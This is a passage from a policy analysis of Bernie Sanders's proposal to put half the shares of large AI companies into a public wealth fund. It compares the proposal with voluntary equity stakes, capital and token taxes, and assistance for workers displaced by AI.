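The fund would partly insure people against losing work to AI. If AI companies took over much of the work that people now do and kept the profit, their shares would rise and so would the fund's payments. But the profit could go to companies that use AI, such as a bank that replaces half its clerks with it, and the fund would own no shares in them. Competition could also leave AI companies with little of the value they create, as it did most past innovators. A tax on all corporate profits would cover the bank's gain, unlike a tax on AI companies alone.

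#### Who would gain and who would lose

The $7 trillion would come from existing shareholders, who include people with pensions and index funds. The table shows the estimated yearly effect on American households, assuming that the fund pays its full $350 billion in cash and that households own AI shares in proportion to their total wealth. The three groups hold roughly 74%, 24% and 2% of that wealth, according to Federal Reserve survey figures.

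| Households | Payment received | Return lost on AI shares | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | $2,570 | $100 | +$2,470 |
| Next 40% | $2,570 | $1,540 | +$1,030 |
| Richest tenth | $2,570 | $19,040 | −$16,470 |

The median household would gain more than it lost. The table probably overstates its loss, because households in the middle hold much of their wealth in their homes and foreigners own some of the shares. The table also assumes that the tax does not reduce the companies' value. If share prices halved, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and would pay about $500 a person.

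### A smaller, voluntary stake

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to Trump administration officials well before Sanders announced his plan. OpenAI also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its April policy paper. According to Fortune, Altman later told Sanders that he too wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. By July he was suggesting 5%, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

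President Trump likes the idea of a public stake, and said in June that under such a plan "the American public essentially becomes a partner", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In the version he has discussed, companies would donate shares to the government. Industry estimates of the amount range from 1% to 5%, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). The shares could go into "Trump accounts", which are federal investment accounts for children. Vice-President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets in advance instead of income later.

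The payments to each person would be small. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Paying out 5% of that each year would provide $3 billion, or less than $9 a person. If every company that Sanders would tax gave up 5% of its shares, the same payout rate would yield about $100 a person.

Shares in an account for a newborn can grow for decades, but a 45-year-old with no children would get nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes opening the accounts first to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults (Anthropic 2026). The accounts could hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds. Anthropic accepts that they would not cushion job losses that come soon. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes only $1,276 in five years.

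### Taxes on AI and on capital

Other proposals would raise money through taxes without redistributing shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), introduced as "early and exploratory", would shift taxation from payrolls towards corporate income and capital gains, the profit from selling assets. Fortune (2026) reported that it also suggests taxes on automated labour, and The Decoder reported that it proposes trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. Doing five days' work in four requires 25% more output per hour, whereas Danish chatbot users were saving about 3% of their time in 2024, though today's tools are much better.

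Venture capitalist Vinod Khosla would exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax and make up the revenue with taxes on capital gains. This would do more for the median worker than Sanders's dividend, because a single person earning $60,000 pays about $5,000 a year in federal income tax, five times the dividend. People who earn too little to owe the tax would gain nothing from the exemption.

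In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported this as a call to tax AI companies, but Amodei recommends only measurement and employment incentives for now. He also thinks that in a world of very fast AI growth, the main challenge would be sharing the benefits rather than encouraging growth. He considers that future likely, but the economy has not reached it.

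Anthropic's framework proposes three sets of measures, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks. Unemployment is a poor trigger for some kinds of harm, as when Britain's handloom weavers lost most of their pay while their numbers were still growing. Anthropic recognises the problem and asks governments to watch wages and labour's share of income too, but it does not say how far either should fall before help begins.

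#### Tax what people buy, then tax the machines

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest changing what governments tax as AI spreads, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). While people still buy most of what the economy produces, governments could tax the AI services sold to them, for example with a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, governments would have to tax computing hardware instead.

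Suppose the economy produces 100, of which people consume 80 and the rest goes into new machines. A 20% tax on consumption raises 16, or 16% of output. Later, AI raises output to 1,000, but 800 of that goes into building more computers and power stations. The same tax now raises 40, which is more money but only 4% of output, because it doesn't reach the 800 spent on investment. A tax on computing hardware would reach that spending, but it would also discourage investment. A consumption tax mostly doesn't, so Korinek and Lockwood would keep the hardware tax for the later stage.

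The later stage is a long way off, since American households still buy about two thirds of what the country produces. Until then, a token tax would fall partly on customers through higher prices. It would also tax firms that use AI to help their staff at the same rate as firms that use it to replace them.

Trammell and Patel favour a worldwide progressive tax on capital. It would apply to the owners of land, factories and banks as well as the owners of AI companies, so nobody would have to decide which firms count as AI firms. The higher rates would fall on larger fortunes, sparing households whose main asset is their home. But governments would have to agree on the tax, because a country acting alone would drive some capital away. Their 2021 agreement on a minimum company tax shows that they can agree on a low rate.

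### Help for people who lose their jobs

A payment to everyone gives a displaced worker no more than anyone else. A man who loses $70,000 in lifetime earnings when his employer shrinks would need seventy years of Sanders's $1,000 annual dividend to recover it. With the same $350 billion a year, the government could instead pay $70,000 each to five million displaced workers each year.

Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have proposed Automation Adjustment Assistance, modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. It would start at about $700 million a year and grow if AI displaced more people, possibly with money from a tax on the largest firms' AI revenue. If employers kept attributing job cuts to AI at the rate they did in the first ten months of 2026, $700 million would come to about $4,800 for each of those jobs. The scheme would also need a test of who lost a job to AI, and a similar test kept many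 workers out of the trade programme.

Wage insurance pays part of the lost wages when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, whatever the reason for the dismissal. Anthropic cites American evidence that it pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but adds that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance does nothing for young people who have never been hired, and they seem to have lost the most so far. For them, Anthropic suggests monthly payments to people who can't find a first job after a documented search, but only once unemployment nears 10%.

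The table compares the main proposals for a single worker on $60,000 with no children.

| Proposal | What it takes | If the worker keeps the job | If AI takes the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half the shares of large AI companies | About $1,000 a year | About $1,000 a year |
| Voluntary 5% stake, if paid in cash | Donated shares | About $100 a year | About $100 a year |
| Khosla's exemption | Capital gains | About $5,000 a year | Little or nothing while out of work |
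| Token tax | Purchases of AI services | Slightly higher prices | Depends on how the government spends it |
| Worldwide capital tax | Large fortunes everywhere | Depends on how governments spend it | Depends on how governments spend it |
| Automation Adjustment Assistance | The federal budget, perhaps AI revenue later | Nothing | A few thousand dollars at first |

None of these plans comes close to fully compensating the workers AI can replace. In Jackson and Kanik's model, keeping those workers at their old living standard requires a tax of up to 25% on the people who build AI.

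### Investment, flight and valuation

Economists often regard a one-time levy as less harmful than a yearly tax, because a tax on existing shares can't undo the investment behind them. But Sanders's tax would apply again whenever a company issued new shares. Suppose a company is worth $200 million after paying the tax, and the government owns half. To pay for a $50 million data centre, the company sells new shares and must give the government an equal number. The government then owns half of the larger company without having contributed to the data centre. The private owners break even only if the data centre adds $100 million to the company's value, twice what it cost.

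Projects funded from profits or loans avoid this problem, because the government bears half the cost through its half of the company. The burden would therefore fall hardest on young companies that rely on shares to raise money and pay engineers. Norway's oil tax avoids the problem through its deductions for investment, and Congress could do something similar by having the government buy its half of new share issues. The $200 million threshold would also give a company that took in $199 million a strong reason not to grow.

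Sanders may not see slower investment as a drawback. His office argues that the public must be able to slow AI down. Slower automation would give workers more time to adjust, but it would also delay any fall in prices or rise in pay from AI.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. To prevent this, the bill would still treat an American AI company that merged into a foreign one as American if its old shareholders kept more than half the stock, or if most senior managers stayed in the US along with at least a quarter of the group's staff, payroll, assets or income. These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to leave, but they would do little to stop a founder from starting the next company in London or Singapore. A tax on AI services is harder to avoid, because the government can collect it where the customer lives.

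Reason objects to the $7 trillion estimate, arguing that the tax itself would lower the companies' value. Sanders's office replies that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any loss and its payments to the public would shrink, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

### A government that owns what it regulates

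The federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that it can't stay neutral if it also owns part of them, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Axios makes the same point about model releases, since officials who held OpenAI shares would have a financial reason not to limit a new OpenAI model. OpenAI's offer of a 5% government stake became public days after Washington delayed its GPT-5.6 model, according to *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* in Tom's Hardware.

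The government already profits from AI companies through the 21% corporate tax, but every profitable company pays it, so the Treasury gains little when one firm takes business from another. A stake in a few named companies, by contrast, gives officials a reason to favour those firms over rivals the government doesn't own. Sanders's bill reduces this problem by taking half of every large company. But American Action Forum stresses that common ownership would put directors with the same instructions on the boards of competing companies, which might weaken the competition between them. The bill forbids such coordination and makes the commission publish its votes every quarter, though a shared habit of voting is hard to prove.

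Political control could also reduce the payments. Directors with five unranked goals could justify almost any vote, and a vote that saved jobs could reduce the profit that funds the dividend. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block the other shareholders but not outvote them if they voted together. Non-voting shares would bring in the same money without the control. Sanders would probably reject them because he wants the public to be able to refuse harmful AI projects as well as profit from good ones.

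DeHaven also objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds on resources their governments already owned or controlled. The bill's rationale is that AI is also a public resource because developers trained it on humanity's books, music, code and conversations. This argument is strongest for companies that train language models and weaker for Nvidia and Dell, which sell hardware but would owe the same 50%.

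### What a divided government could pass

Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports a poll of 1,690 adults by the research firm Verasight in which 69% supported Sanders's proposal to transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund. Support was 64% when the question mentioned Sanders. People often answer such questions before hearing the arguments against, which here would include losses in their own retirement accounts. Only 30% trusted the government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model is safe, so it may be harder to win support for the commission than for the dividend.

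Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when their leaders would supply the lists of possible commissioners. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (the newsletter Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is a weak mandate for a wealth fund. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring stricter safety rules did well. These results matter because Sanders had complained in June that the companies' ability to spend against opponents was hindering talks with their executives.

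Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a 50% tax is very unlikely before then. A voluntary stake has a better chance because each side needs something from the other. In February 2025, Trump signed an order calling for a sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven points out that a president can't create one by executive order. Congress would have to pass a law, and Democrats could ask for larger stakes, an independent board or payments to adults in return for their votes.

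Companies would also have to take part, but leaders who publicly support sharing the gains have rarely backed a particular bill. The findings in Sanders's bill list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of a fund or of payments to the public. Musk had called for "universal HIGH INCOME" cheques from the federal government, which is not a promise to give up shares. Anthropic had described wealth funds in a 2025 list of ideas that it said were not necessarily its own positions. In its June 2026 framework, it names them as one possibility if unemployment passes its historical peaks, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would give 5% when OpenAI suggested that every leading lab do so.

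Company leaders have a reason to settle. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), Amodei warned billionaires that if they did not back a good tax on AI wealth, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". A settlement may become harder to reach with time. According to news reports in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, were expected to sell shares to the public. Once pension and index funds hold those shares, taking half of them would cost millions of savers money, and more voters would have a reason to object. A deal at OpenAI's 5%, across all the companies that Sanders would tax, would be worth about $250 a year to an average household.
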